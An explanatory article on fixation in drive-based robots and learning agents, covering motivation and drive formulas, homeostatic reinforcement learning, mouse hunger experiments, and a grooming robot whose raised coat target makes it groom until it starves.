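# Fixation in drive-based agents: how one drive takes control of behaviour

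## How a drive-based agent chooses what to do, and what counts as fixation

A drive-based agent is a robot, simulated animal or program that acts on internal needs instead of working through a fixed list of tasks. It tracks a few internal quantities, such as its remaining energy or the condition of its body, and tries to keep each one near a preferred value. At every moment it compares how urgent its needs are and acts on one of them. The design draws on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and on control theory, and roboticists have used it since the 1990s for machines that have to look after themselves. Fixation is a failure in which the agent keeps acting on one need even though doing so no longer does any good or another need is close to a dangerous level.

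### The parts of a simple agent

*A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders* (Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero, 2019) describes a wheeled robot five centimetres across that feeds at light patches on the floor and grooms by rubbing its sides against plastic pipes. It was built to study compulsive behaviour ("OC" means obsessive-compulsive), but its healthy version is a good example of a drive-based agent. Two of its needs, energy and the condition of its outer surface, are enough to introduce the vocabulary. The surface represents an animal's fur or feathers and is called the "coat" here.

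Energy and coat are *regulated variables*. Each ranges from 0 to 1,000 and falls over time. Feeding raises energy, and grooming raises coat. The *target*, or set point, is the value the agent treats as ideal, here 1,000 for both. Energy also has a fatal limit of zero, where the robot stops for good. Coat has no fatal limit, and a robot with a ruined coat moves about as well as before.

The *deficit* is the gap that the agent perceives between a variable and its target. An agent with a wrong target or a faulty internal sensor will therefore act on a deficit that does not match its real condition. A deficit produces a *drive*, a pressure to act. In this robot the drive equals the deficit, so with energy at 600 both are 400, but a designer can weight the needs differently. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, mention giving extra priority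 to resources that are hard to obtain, so that the agent starts looking for them earlier. *Satiation* is the fall in the drive to feed as the agent eats and its energy deficit shrinks.

Needs alone would make a poor guide, since what the agent can do depends on what is nearby. A *cue* is a perceived sign that something able to satisfy a drive is close, and the robot scores cues from 0 to 100. Deficit and cue together give the *motivation*, the strength with which a drive competes for control:

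motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The constant α sets how much cues count. Lewis and colleagues used 0.05, which they chose in trial runs because it gave a healthy robot enough persistence to stay alive. At that setting, a cue of 100 multiplies the deficit by six. With no cue, the motivation equals the deficit, so a hungry robot will search for food it cannot see. An earlier rule by McFarland and Spier used only the product of cue and deficit. A robot with no charging station in view then had zero motivation to recharge, however flat its battery, so they had to add a small permanent background cue. Under either rule, motivation is zero when the deficit is zero, however strong the cue.

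### One choice, worked through

*Action selection* is the process of choosing which motivation governs behaviour at each moment. The grooming robot recalculates and ranks its motivations ten times a second and gives control to the strongest. This rule is called *winner-take-all*.

Suppose the robot's energy is 600 and its coat is 900, and it is beside a grooming post with no food in sight. No cue amplifies the energy deficit of 400, so the motivation to feed is 400. The coat deficit is 100, but the post gives a full cue of 100, so the motivation to groom is 100 + 100 × 0.05 × 100 = 600. The robot therefore grooms, even though its energy deficit is four times its coat deficit.

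This can be sensible, even though it looks wrong. The robot has no map or memory, and finds things by wandering until it meets them. Using a post within reach saves a later search, and an energy level of 600 is far from fatal. The visit also ends by itself. Each stroke against the post adds 20 units to the coat, so after two strokes the coat deficit is 60 and the motivation to groom is 360, which is less than 400, and the robot leaves to look for food. Once the post is out of range, the motivation to groom drops to 60, which is too low to make the robot turn back.

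*Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016) calls this opportunistic consumption, meaning that the agent starts using a resource while the matching deficit is not its largest. How opportunistic an agent is depends heavily on α. In the example, an α of 0.03 would leave the two motivations tied at 400, and with a smaller α the robot would ignore the post and go straight to find food.

A winner-take-all rule gives the second-strongest motivation no share of the behaviour, even if it loses by only 599 to 600. *Analyzing the Performance of “Winner-Take-All” and “Voting-Based” Action Selection Policies* (Avila-García, Cañamero and te Boekhorst, 2003) contrasts this rule with voting, in which the motivations cooperate in choosing an action. The grooming robot's rule is slightly less strict, because a lower-ranked behaviour may run alongside the winner if it needs different parts of the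 body. The robot can therefore take a mouthful of food as it rolls over a patch on its way to a post, but it can't eat while standing at the post, because the food is somewhere else.

Designs of this kind are still in use. *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* (2026) describes Mini, a desktop social robot whose hunger, thirst and boredom are measured as deficits from an ideal value of 100. Mini acts on a deficit only once it reaches 30 units, which takes about 750 seconds for hunger and 300 for boredom. A timeout stops the robot from repeatedly asking for food.

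### The two-resource problem

Ethologists and roboticists commonly compare ways of choosing what to do using the *two-resource problem*, which later literature credits to Spier and McFarland (1997). An agent needs two different resources to survive and must decide which to seek and when. It is the simplest test in which meeting one need can mean neglecting another.

In the version that Lewis and Cañamero ran, a walking humanoid robot needs food and drink, represented by red and green balls fixed around the walls of an arena. Both deficits run from 0 to 100 and grow by 0.4 units a second, and one bite or sip removes 10 units. Each mouthful therefore offsets 25 seconds of growth in one deficit, while the other keeps growing. A robot that starts with both deficits at 20 and finds nothing dies after three minutes and twenty seconds.

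An agent can fail this test by switching goals too often. If it heads for food, turns back for water when thirst slightly exceeds hunger, and turns again before it has drunk much, it will spend its time walking and satisfy neither need. This is usually called dithering, and the usual remedy is some tendency to continue what the agent is already doing. Fixation occurs when that tendency is too strong for the circumstances, or when something else keeps one motivation dominant.

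### Reward as a fall in drive

The grooming robot does not learn, but many other drive-based agents do. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward over time. In most such systems, the designer decides what counts as reward.

The psychologist Clark Hull argued in 1943 that drive reduction is a central cause of learning, and Keramati and Gutkin later turned this idea into a form of reinforcement learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) sets out the resulting framework, in which the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the agent's overall drive, meaning the distance of its internal state from the target state. A meal rewards a hungry agent because it brings energy closer to the target, but if energy is already at the target, the same meal pushes it past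 and the reward is negative. In principle, this should protect the agent against fixation, because serving a need stops being rewarding once the need is met.

When later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones, an agent that maximises this kind of reward also minimises its deviations from target over the long run. It may still let one variable get worse for a time, so a growing deficit is not in itself a malfunction. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, where body temperature rises above normal because this helps the immune system recover.

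### What counts as fixation

Lewis and colleagues treat grooming as compulsive when an animal does it to the point of harming itself or neglecting its other needs. They also define an obsession, for a robot, as a persistent state in its decision process that brings no benefit, either because the robot cannot act on it or because acting on it would not improve its condition. Fixation extends both ideas to any drive. *Capture* is the process by which a drive gains control, and fixation is the drive keeping that control when either of two things is true:

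- further action on the drive brings no benefit;
- a neglected variable is approaching a fatal or otherwise critical level.

An agent is fixated if it keeps doing something that no longer achieves anything, or if it keeps doing something useful while a more urgent need goes unmet. A robot that keeps grooming when its coat is already at 1,000 is fixated even if its energy is at 900, because the extra strokes achieve nothing. A robot whose coat is at 500 and improving with every stroke is also fixated if it keeps grooming after its energy has fallen to 80.

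Useful persistence meets neither test. For example, an agent at a food patch might have an energy deficit of 400 and a coat deficit of 300, with no post in view. Once eating has brought the energy deficit down to 300, the two deficits are equal, but the agent keeps eating because the food cue multiplies the remaining energy deficit by six. It stops only when that deficit is down to about 50. Lewis and Cañamero count all the eating after the deficits become equal as persistence. Each mouthful still helps, and the coat is in no danger. If the agent left as soon as the deficits were equal, it would be looking for food again almost at once.

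It is also not fixation when one need takes over completely for good reason. An agent with its energy at 60 and its coat at 200 should spend all its time looking for food. A record of its behaviour would show one drive in total control, but that drive serves the variable nearest its fatal limit, and finding food would relieve the need.

Both tests require judgement. It would be odd to call an agent fixated just because it has searched for food for a minute and found none, so the first test has to depend on whether further action *can* help. An observer looking down on the arena can often tell this even when the agent cannot. The second test needs a line between low and critical. Lewis and colleagues sort the lowest variable into bands, with values up to 100 highly critical, up to 200 critical and up to 300 in the danger zone. Fixed bands are convenient, but what matters is how much time the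 agent has left. If energy drains at ten units a second, a level of 200 leaves twenty seconds, which is plenty beside a food patch but too little where a search usually takes thirty.

### Measuring it

The obvious measure of fixation is the share of time each drive takes, counted either by what the agent is doing or by which motivation ranks highest. In the healthy version of the grooming robot, the motivation to groom ranked highest for 67.5 per cent of the robots' combined lifetime, but grooming took up only 34.5 per cent. The robots spent much of the difference looking for a post. Two of the robot's four needs are grooming needs, because it has a separate coat variable for each side of its body, so grooming normally takes a large share of its time. A share of time is therefore informative only when compared with a healthy baseline for the same agent in the same surroundings.

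Variance across the variables at a given moment shows how evenly the agent is meeting its needs, but higher variance does not always mean the agent is worse off. When Lewis and Cañamero raised α from 0.1 to 0.6 in an arena with plenty of food and drink, the mean variance of the deficits rose from 28.0 to 71.2, but the robot's average discomfort, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 49.8 to 27.1. This happened because the robot persisted for longer at each resource. Variance also does not show a decline that all the variables share.

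The lowest variable bears most directly on the second test, and a researcher can report how much of an agent's life it spent in each danger band. For a single figure that covers every variable, the choice is between two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean adds the values and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root, a square root for two variables and a fourth root for four. Some invented states of the two-variable agent show how the measures come apart:

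| State | Energy | Coat | Variance | Lowest variable | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Starving, well groomed | 50 | 1,000 | 225,625 | 50 | 525 | 224 |
| Dead, well groomed | 0 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Both needs neglected | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean gives the starving agent a higher health score than the balanced one, and gives the dead agent the same score as the balanced one. The perfect coat makes up for the missing energy in the sum, though it doesn't help the agent survive. The geometric mean uses a product, so a value near zero greatly lowers the result. *Hedonic quality or reward?* therefore prefers the geometric version, in which discomfort reaches its maximum if and only if the agent is dead.

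That correspondence holds because both needs in the food-and-drink experiments are fatal if they go unmet. In the grooming robot, a coat at zero also sends the geometric mean to zero, but the robot is still alive. Lifetime averages also stop at death, so an agent that dies early with one variable in excellent order can still have a respectable arithmetic mean. Survival time therefore has to be reported alongside these averages.

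None of these figures is enough to settle the first test. A researcher also has to compare the log of behaviour with the log of the variable that the behaviour is meant to improve, for instance by counting the seconds the agent spent grooming when its coat was already at its maximum.

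## When one deficit outweighs all the others

In the grooming robot, the drive equals the deficit, so doubling the deficit doubles the drive. Many learning agents have a steeper drive, so doubling a large deficit much more than doubles the drive. The steeper the drive, the more the agent focuses on its largest deficit. This is harmless, and often useful, as long as the agent can reduce that deficit.

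### The shape of the drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine all of an agent's deficits into one number:

D = (|d₁|^n + |d₂|^n + …)^(1/m)

D is the overall drive, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the deficits. The exponent n gives large deficits extra weight, and the root m compresses the total. Reward is again the fall in D. Yoshida and colleagues use the same formula with m and n swapped.

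Suppose an agent has two deficits and can reduce either by a very small amount. Differentiating D gives the reward per unit of relief, or marginal reward. For the first variable it is

(n/m) × S^(1/m − 1) × d₁^(n−1), where S = d₁^n + d₂^n

The expression for the second variable differs only in its last factor, which contains d₂ instead of d₁. Dividing one by the other cancels everything else, including m, and leaves

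ratio of marginal rewards = (d₁/d₂)^(n−1)

| Deficits | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

At n = 1, a unit of relief is worth the same whichever deficit it reduces, so the agent chooses by portion size or walking distance. At n = 4, a value Keramati and Gutkin used in some of their simulations, the smaller of two very unequal deficits has little effect on the choice.

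A steep drive does not cause fixation by itself. An agent that always takes the larger reward works on its largest deficit until that deficit falls to the level of the next largest. The ratio then stays close to 1 and the agent attends to both. If the agent can meet every need, a high n evens out its deficits.

### How one deficit devalues the relief of another

The root m changes the size of each reward but not the ranking. When m is greater than 1, the factor S^(1/m − 1) shrinks as any deficit grows, so a large deficit lowers the reward for relieving each of the others. When m equals 1, the factor is always 1 and a large deficit doesn't have this effect.

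When n = 4 and m = 2, an agent with a thirst deficit of 10 and no hunger earns a reward of 20 for each unit of relief from thirst. If its thirst deficit stays at 10 but its hunger deficit is also 10, the reward falls to about 14. The reward is about 5 with a hunger deficit of 20, and 0.8 with a hunger deficit of 50.

Keramati and Gutkin want n > m > 1. The first condition, n > m, makes food more rewarding to a hungrier agent, because with a single deficit the formula reduces to D = d^(n/m), which steepens as d grows only if n exceeds m. The second, m > 1, makes needs compete. As evidence of such competition they cite animal experiments, including one in which a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. Their text describes this effect as inhibition, but the inequality they print for it has its sign reversed. Yoshida and colleagues print it correctly.

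Suppression leaves the ranking of needs unchanged, but it matters when something outside the formula also counts, such as effort. Suppose that the effort of walking to the water reduces the agent's reward by 1 for every unit of thirst it will relieve there. The trip is well worth making at a hunger deficit of 20, but at 50 the agent will leave the water alone, even if there is no food anywhere and it has nothing better to do. The same applies to any reward that a designer adds to the drives, such as one for finishing a task.

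### A need that nothing can meet

Suppose the grooming robot's coat is at 0 and its arena contains no grooming posts. A coat at 0 does not kill the robot, but it produces a deficit of 1,000, the largest the scale allows. With nothing in view, the motivation to groom is also 1,000. The motivation to feed is 400 when energy is at 600 and 900 when energy is at 100. It reaches 1,000 only when energy reaches 0, which kills the robot. Unless food comes into view, the motivation to groom stays higher than the motivation to feed for as long as the robot lives.

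A food cue can save the robot. At full strength, the cue multiplies the energy deficit by six, so feeding wins whenever energy is below about 833. A weak cue of 20 doubles the deficit, so feeding wins below 500. Because the robot wanders as it searches for posts, it will sometimes pass food, and in an arena with plenty of food it could live for a long time. An agent with a map would probably do worse, because it would keep returning to where posts used to be.

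A broken post is more dangerous than no post. If the robot can see one that no longer restores its coat, the full grooming cue raises the motivation to groom to 6,000. Feeding cannot match that while the robot is alive, even with food directly in front of it, so the robot will rub against the post until it starves. (A target set slightly too high leaves a smaller permanent deficit and a milder version of the same problem.)

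Agents that learn from drive reduction have a partial defence against fixation. Rubbing against a broken post leaves D unchanged, so it produces no reward, and the agent gradually stops expecting any. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an older experiment in which thirsty animals behaved like this. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and offered a yellow one, which delivered water by mouth to one group and directly into the stomach to the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The stomach group never took up pecking the yellow key, although those animals were still thirsty and the key would have helped them.

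In the model, the agent estimates from taste and other sensations how much an outcome will reduce its drive, so it expects no benefit from water that bypasses the mouth. The defence therefore works only if the estimate is right. If an agent with a deficit of 1,000 and a steep drive still expects grooming to reduce the deficit, it will expect a very large reward from grooming.

A stuck coat deficit makes food less rewarding even after the agent has given up on its coat. With n = 4 and m = 2, each unit of food would normally bring a reward of 800 at an energy deficit of 400. With the coat stuck at 0, the reward falls to 126, so the agent is willing to make only about a sixth as much effort to eat. The effect weakens as the agent gets hungrier. At an energy deficit of 900, the stuck coat cuts the reward from 1,800 to about 1,130.

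### Fatal and harmless needs on one scale

These problems arise because a point of coat counts as much as a point of energy, although only a loss of energy can kill the robot. The coat's drive is *mis-scaled*, meaning that its gain, weight or target is out of proportion to the need it serves. A designer can cause this just by giving every variable the same range.

A steep drive also makes the choice of units matter more. If a designer records the coat in units half the size, the recorded deficit and the recorded effect of each stroke both double. This doubles the value of a stroke relative to a mouthful of food when n = 1, and multiplies it by sixteen when n = 4.

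The obvious fix is to give each drive a weight, as Konidaris and Barto did in an early learning agent to favour hard-to-reach resources. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues left the weights out, partly because the theory is simpler without them and partly because their agent learns how much of each resource is available. In a later version of the work, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues object on principle to a designer supplying the priorities, because real animals work them out internally.

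That argument is reasonable for scarcity, which an agent can discover by looking around. It is much weaker for lethality, because an agent can only discover that a limit is fatal by reaching it. Animals also do not learn all of their priorities within one lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin themselves suggest that evolution sets the exponents and the targets, which would mean that each animal receives them from outside.

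A designer could also derive the drive from the chance of survival. Keramati and Gutkin point out that D can stand for the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state, and Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the drive function is compatible with survival curves measured in ecology. With drives built from such curves, an almost empty battery would add a great deal to D, while a ruined coat would add nothing. However, the designer would have to know the curves, and the agent would have no motivation to meet important needs that don't affect its survival, which could include a robot's job.

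### Hunger against other drives in animals

Biologists can switch hunger on directly to test how far it suppresses other needs. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when an animal goes without food, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, used these neurons to test how hunger competes with thirst, fear and the need for company.

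*Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear*, from Neuroscience News, describes experiments in which mice were made hungry by 24 hours without food or by stimulation of their AgRP neurons. Thirsty mice that were also hungry ate more and drank less than mice that were only thirsty. Hungry mice spent more time in the exposed centre of an arena, or in a chamber that smelled of fox, if there was food there. Hungry mice that had been kept alone preferred a chamber with food to one with another mouse, whereas well-fed isolated mice strongly preferred the company.

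In many of these tests, hunger suppressed the other drive only when the mice could get at food. In a follow-up experiment, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019, *Need-based prioritization of behavior*) put a receptive female into a male's cage for 20 minutes and scored his behaviour second by second. They tested males in five states, with 16 mice per group: fed, fasted for 18 hours, fasted for 48 hours, fed with AgRP stimulation during the trial, and fed with stimulation only beforehand. When there was food in the cage, males spent less time on mating the longer they had fasted, but when there was none, they spent about the same time on it in all five states.

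Conversely, males ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and made up for it after she left.

The fed mice that received stimulation throughout the trial spent the least time mating. AgRP neurons normally stop firing when food is present, but the laser kept them active, so eating could not turn the signal off. Of the animal experiments, this comes closest to a need that nothing can meet. These mice had no shortage of energy, yet they ate at the expense of mating, which satisfies the first test for fixation.

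Insects show a similar dependence on cues. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026), fruit flies had to cross an electrified barrier to reach food. Starvation made the flies more willing to take the shocks, but only if they could smell food.

This seems to count against the drive equation, in which suppression depends only on the deficits and should persist when the food is removed. It better fits McFarland and Spier's older rule, under which a need has no influence without a cue. But when a male has a female in his cage and no food, mating is the only large reward available. He may mate even if hunger has made it less rewarding, so the time he spends mating is a poor measure of how much he values it.

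In one exception to the pattern, hunger changed behaviour towards something other than food while food was absent. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* reports that virgin female mice became more likely to attack pups after going without food, an effect that levelled off after three hours. Giving the food back reduced the attacks.

Dopamine, a brain chemical, tracks the value of rewards and of the cues that predict them, so recordings of it are more direct evidence about value. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that activating AgRP neurons raised the dopamine response to food and lowered the response to cocaine, which is the kind of suppression the equation describes. But Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron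 cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, found no significant change in the response to a tone that signalled water, although the response to a food tone more than doubled. Water is a more relevant comparison than cocaine, because thirst is another bodily need. However, the mice in that test had free access to water beforehand, so they had little thirst for hunger to suppress. Neither experiment measured how hunger changes the value of water to a thirsty animal.

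*Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that mice eat less and their AgRP neurons become less active when a predator appears, but that a greater need for calories makes the mice search for food again. Korotkova (2026), in *Balancing acts*, reviews work on another group of hypothalamic neurons, which respond to the hormone leptin. Activating them reduces eating in moderately hungry mice but not in very hungry ones. A steep drive would produce both findings, because its rivals could compete with it when the deficit is moderate but not when it is extreme.

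Mice do not follow a strict largest-deficit-first rule, though. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices between a food spout and a water spout, in 22 sessions with 15 animals. The mice stayed with one spout for long runs and switched at unpredictable moments, whereas an agent that always served its larger deficit would bring the two level and then alternate regularly. The balance of needs affected which spout a mouse chose, but its previous choice was a better predictor. Unlike the deterministic rule, random switching lets an agent sometimes serve the smaller need even if the larger one never shrinks.

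### When one drive should dominate, and how steep it has to be

One drive should take over when its variable will reach a fatal limit before the others do and acting on it can still prevent that. Korotkova notes that prey animals forage in riskier places as starvation approaches, which is sensible because staying safe is no use to an animal about to starve. It is also sensible for a hungry mouse to stop eating when a predator arrives, because the predator could kill it sooner than hunger will.

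The size of a deficit is only a rough guide to how soon a resource will run out. Suppose an agent's energy is at 300 and falls by one unit a second, while its water is at 500 and falls by five. It has 300 seconds of energy left and 100 seconds of water, so it should look for water first. But its energy deficit is larger, at 700 against 500, so the drive equation favours food. Raising n strengthens this mistaken preference, from a factor of 1.4 with n = 2 to 2.7 with n = 4.

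The argument for steep drives is that a flat one, like the arithmetic mean, can give a balanced state and a deadly one the same value. With n = m = 1, an agent with food and water both at 500 has an overall drive of 1,000, and so does an agent with food at 950 and water at 50. With n = 4 and m = 2, the second agent's drive is about two and a half times the first's. Keramati and Gutkin add that a steep drive makes an agent avoid risk. In their simulation, an agent learned to prefer a steady supply of energy to an erratic one with the same average, because it lost more from a rare large deficit than from frequent small ones.

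Keramati and Gutkin's simulations also show that steepness is not always necessary. Each agent had a single internal variable with a target of 0, which it could raise or lower by one unit per trial. It began with no knowledge of which states were bad. One agent that started 30 units from the target never went more than 40 units away in a million trials, and the furthest any of 100,000 agents went in 1,500 trials was 61 units. Every step away from the target brought a small punishment, which was enough to turn the agents back long before they reached an extreme. When Keramati and Gutkin repeated the simulation with m = n = 1, starting from the target, the agents still avoided extreme states.

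That result refutes the general claim that an agent needs a steep drive to stay out of danger. It leaves open the harder case of two competing needs, because the agent had only one variable to regulate. That variable also didn't drain by itself, and correcting it carried no penalty. With two resources, a flat drive is a handicap, at least for an agent that looks only one mouthful ahead. With a flat drive, the agent values a sip of water no more when it is dying of thirst than when it is slightly thirsty, so if it is standing beside food, a long walk to water may never seem worthwhile.

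A moderate exponent is enough to fix this. With a water deficit of 950 and a food deficit of 50, n = 2 makes a unit of water 19 times as rewarding as a unit of food, which would be enough to justify most walks to water. Raising n to 4 increases the factor to nearly 7,000, which rarely changes the decision but makes the agent more vulnerable to fixating on a need it cannot meet. If the agent still believes that grooming works, relieving a coat stuck at 0 (a deficit of 1,000) will seem 2.5 times as rewarding as relieving an energy deficit of 400 when n is 2, and almost 16 times as rewarding when n is 4.

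## Targets that cannot be reached: robot experiments and compulsion

Even where food and grooming posts are plentiful, a need can go unmet because the agent's target is wrong. If the target for its coat is higher than the coat can ever reach, a deficit remains however much the agent grooms, and that deficit keeps producing a drive. Psychiatric theories suggest something similar about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have recurrent unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking (compulsions). Two robot studies have tested whether an unreachable target produces this kind of behaviour.

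### Two theories of why a compulsion does not stop

In 1987 the psychiatrist Roger Pitman described OCD in terms of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting, and the difference, or *error signal*, switches the heating on. When the error reaches zero, the heating goes off. The error signal is the same thing as a deficit. In Pitman's model, a person with OCD has a high error signal that no action can bring to zero, so someone with clean hands still perceives them as contaminated and washes again. The person would experience the remaining error as doubt or a feeling that something is incomplete. Lewis and colleagues, who based their grooming robot partly on this model, list the three causes that Pitman considered: a conflict between control systems, a disturbance of attention, and a defect in the comparator,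 the part that calculates the difference.

Daphna Joel's *signal attenuation* model (2006) attributes compulsion to weak feedback. Normally, a signal marks the success of an action, and the action stops. If the signal is too weak, the action continues. To produce this effect, experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, with a light and a sound marking each success. They then weaken the signal by presenting the light and sound without food. In a final test without food, the rats press the lever many extra times.

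Any rat presses more than usual when its food stops coming, so the test must pick out the compulsive presses. *Assessment of Repetitive and Compulsive Behaviors Induced by Pramipexole in Rats* explains that after ordinary training, the extra presses end with a visit to the food tray. After signal attenuation, the rats make more presses without then visiting the tray, and these presses count as compulsive. This is a little awkward for Pitman's model, since a rat that pressed because it still lacked food would presumably look for the food.

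Drug studies give the test some support. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* (2024) reports that the excess pressing falls after a dose of fluvoxamine or paroxetine, antidepressants of the type doctors prescribe for OCD. Researchers can't use the test to study long courses of a drug, because the drug would interfere with the early training. Ehmer, Crown and colleagues showed in *Evidence for Distinct Forms of Compulsivity in the SAPAP3 Mutant-Mouse Model* (2020) that the procedure also works in mice, for which good genetic models of OCD exist.

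Lewis and colleagues combined the two theories by raising the robot's target for its coat above the highest value the coat can reach. In Pitman's terms this is a comparator defect, and it also removes the internal signal that grooming has succeeded.

### Sixty runs with three targets

The robot operated in a walled square 80 centimetres across, with two food patches and two grooming posts. It started each run in the centre, with its energy and both sides of its coat at 500, and the run lasted six minutes unless the robot died first. Another variable, *integrity*, represented the physical condition of its body and started at 900. Collisions and hard rubbing lowered integrity, which recovered slowly, and the robot died if integrity reached zero.

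The coat could not rise above 1,000. Lewis and colleagues ran the robot 20 times each with a true target of 1,000, a target of 1,100 and a target of 1,200. They changed nothing else.

| | Target 1,000 | Target 1,100 | Target 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 20 runs | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Time spent grooming | 34.5% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Time spent eating | 21.3% | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Time with grooming as the strongest motivation | 67.5% | 71.0% | 86.5% |
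| Time with a side of the coat at zero | 13.8% | 12.5% | 27.0% |
| Average health (geometric mean) | 456.5 | 501.1 | 344.9 |

Of the 19 robots that died with a target of 1,200, 17 ran out of energy while grooming a side that was already at 1,000. Their last strokes achieved nothing while their energy fell to zero, so they meet both tests for fixation. The other two had left a post less than five seconds before they died. One was looking for food, and the other was looking for a post again. The robots in this group lived for 134 seconds on average.

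The two deaths with a true target look more like bad luck. Both robots groomed for a while and left to find food, but came across the second post on the way. They groomed there for about a second, moved on, and died 49 seconds into the run without finding a food patch.

Lewis and colleagues had picked 1,200 because the robot often groomed itself to death at that setting in pilot runs. The 19 deaths therefore confirm that the effect is reliable at an extreme value, but they are little evidence of how large an error must be to cause harm.

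The robots with the highest target also tended to perfect one side of the coat and neglect the other. This happens because the sensors let a robot at a post detect it only on the side it is grooming, so the cue amplifies the motivation for that side alone. With a target of 1,200, a perfect side beside a post produces a motivation of 1,200. Even a completely neglected side, with a deficit of 1,200 but no cue, only matches that motivation. Lewis and colleagues compare this with people who pick at their skin in one place until it is injured.

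They also looked for something like an obsession, a persistent internal state that did not benefit the robot. While the robots were searching, grooming was the strongest motivation 78.5 per cent of the time with a true target and 95.2 per cent with a target of 1,200. These figures probably overstate the resemblance to an obsession, because a robot with one side of its coat at zero would benefit from finding a post, even if food would be more useful.

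### Where grooming becomes unstoppable

The robot's motivation formula gives the point at which hunger can no longer interrupt. Call the target T. When the coat is perfect, the perceived deficit is T − 1,000, and a full-strength cue from the post multiplies it by six. The motivation to feed, with no food in view, equals the energy deficit, which reaches 1,000 only when the robot dies. Hunger therefore cannot win if

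6 × (T − 1,000) ≥ 1,000

which gives T ≥ 1,166.7. Targets on either side of this value have very different effects:

| Target | Motivation to groom a perfect coat at a post | Energy level at which hunger takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | The robot leaves before the coat is perfect |
| 1,100 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,150 | 900 | 100 |
| 1,167 | 1,000 | 0 (dead) |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | Never |

Raising the target from 1,100 to 1,150 removes most of the robot's safety margin. Energy drains at about ten units a second, judging by the robots that starved in 49 seconds from a starting level of 500. A robot that leaves the post with 400 units therefore has about 40 seconds to find food, while one that leaves with 100 has about ten.

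The calculation assumes a full-strength cue. With a target of 1,200, the cue has to be at least 80 out of 100 to hold the robot until it dies. The recorded motivations suggest that the cue was often at full strength. The false target and the cue are dangerous only in combination. Away from the post, the same robot's motivation to groom is only 200 when its coat is perfect, and it will look for food as soon as its energy drops below 800.

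The threshold also depends on α, the constant that sets how much cues count, and equals 1,000 + 1,000/(1 + 100α). Lewis and colleagues point out that raising α above the 0.05 they used would bring the threshold closer to 1,000. With α at 0.1, the threshold would be about 1,091, so a target of 1,100, which did no measurable harm in the experiment, would trap the robot.

Even a healthy robot is stuck at a post for a while. With the true target, hunger cannot take over until the coat is above about 833, which the robot soon reaches. With a target of 1,100, the coat has to be above about 933. The three robots that died in that group had all stopped grooming before they died, so the longer wait helps to explain their deaths. One left its second post with six seconds' worth of energy. Another had both sides of its coat at zero after 200 seconds, groomed for about a minute and left with 15 seconds'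 worth. The third left a post with 30 seconds' worth, met another post while looking for food and spent ten seconds there. Lewis and colleagues note that the first two had badly neglected coats, so more than one need was pressing. The raised target would have lengthened the time all three spent at a post.

Damage, like hunger, can end grooming. A post is also an obstacle, and rubbing against it can damage the robot, so low integrity produces a motivation to move away. This motivation has an advantage over hunger because the post itself is the cue for it. If the post registered as an obstacle at full strength, avoidance would exceed even a motivation of 1,200 once integrity fell below 800. The robots seldom took enough damage for this to happen. In the runs with a target of 1,200, avoidance was the strongest motivation for only 0.32 per cent of the time, so the experiment did not show whether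 it would have saved them.

### A slightly false target may do no harm

Of the 17 robots that survived with a target of 1,100, 16 perfected a side of their coat and did not stop grooming it at once. The extra strokes were useless, so by the first test these robots were briefly fixated. Yet on most measures the group did slightly better than the robots with a true target. Its robots had higher average health and spent less time with a side of the coat at zero. They groomed more but ate almost as much. The extra grooming time came from searching, which fell from about 44 per cent of their lives to 40, because a robot that stays longer at each post needs to find posts less often.

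None of these differences was statistically significant, and one more robot died. Lewis and colleagues treat the benefit as a hypothesis for later work, and note that they chose 1,100 only because it was halfway to the extreme value. Pronin, Wellacott and colleagues (2021), in *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders*, repeat the result as if the raised target had been shown to improve health. The benefit is also doubtful because two of the four variables in the average are sides of the coat, so extra grooming can raise the score without making the robot better at staying alive.

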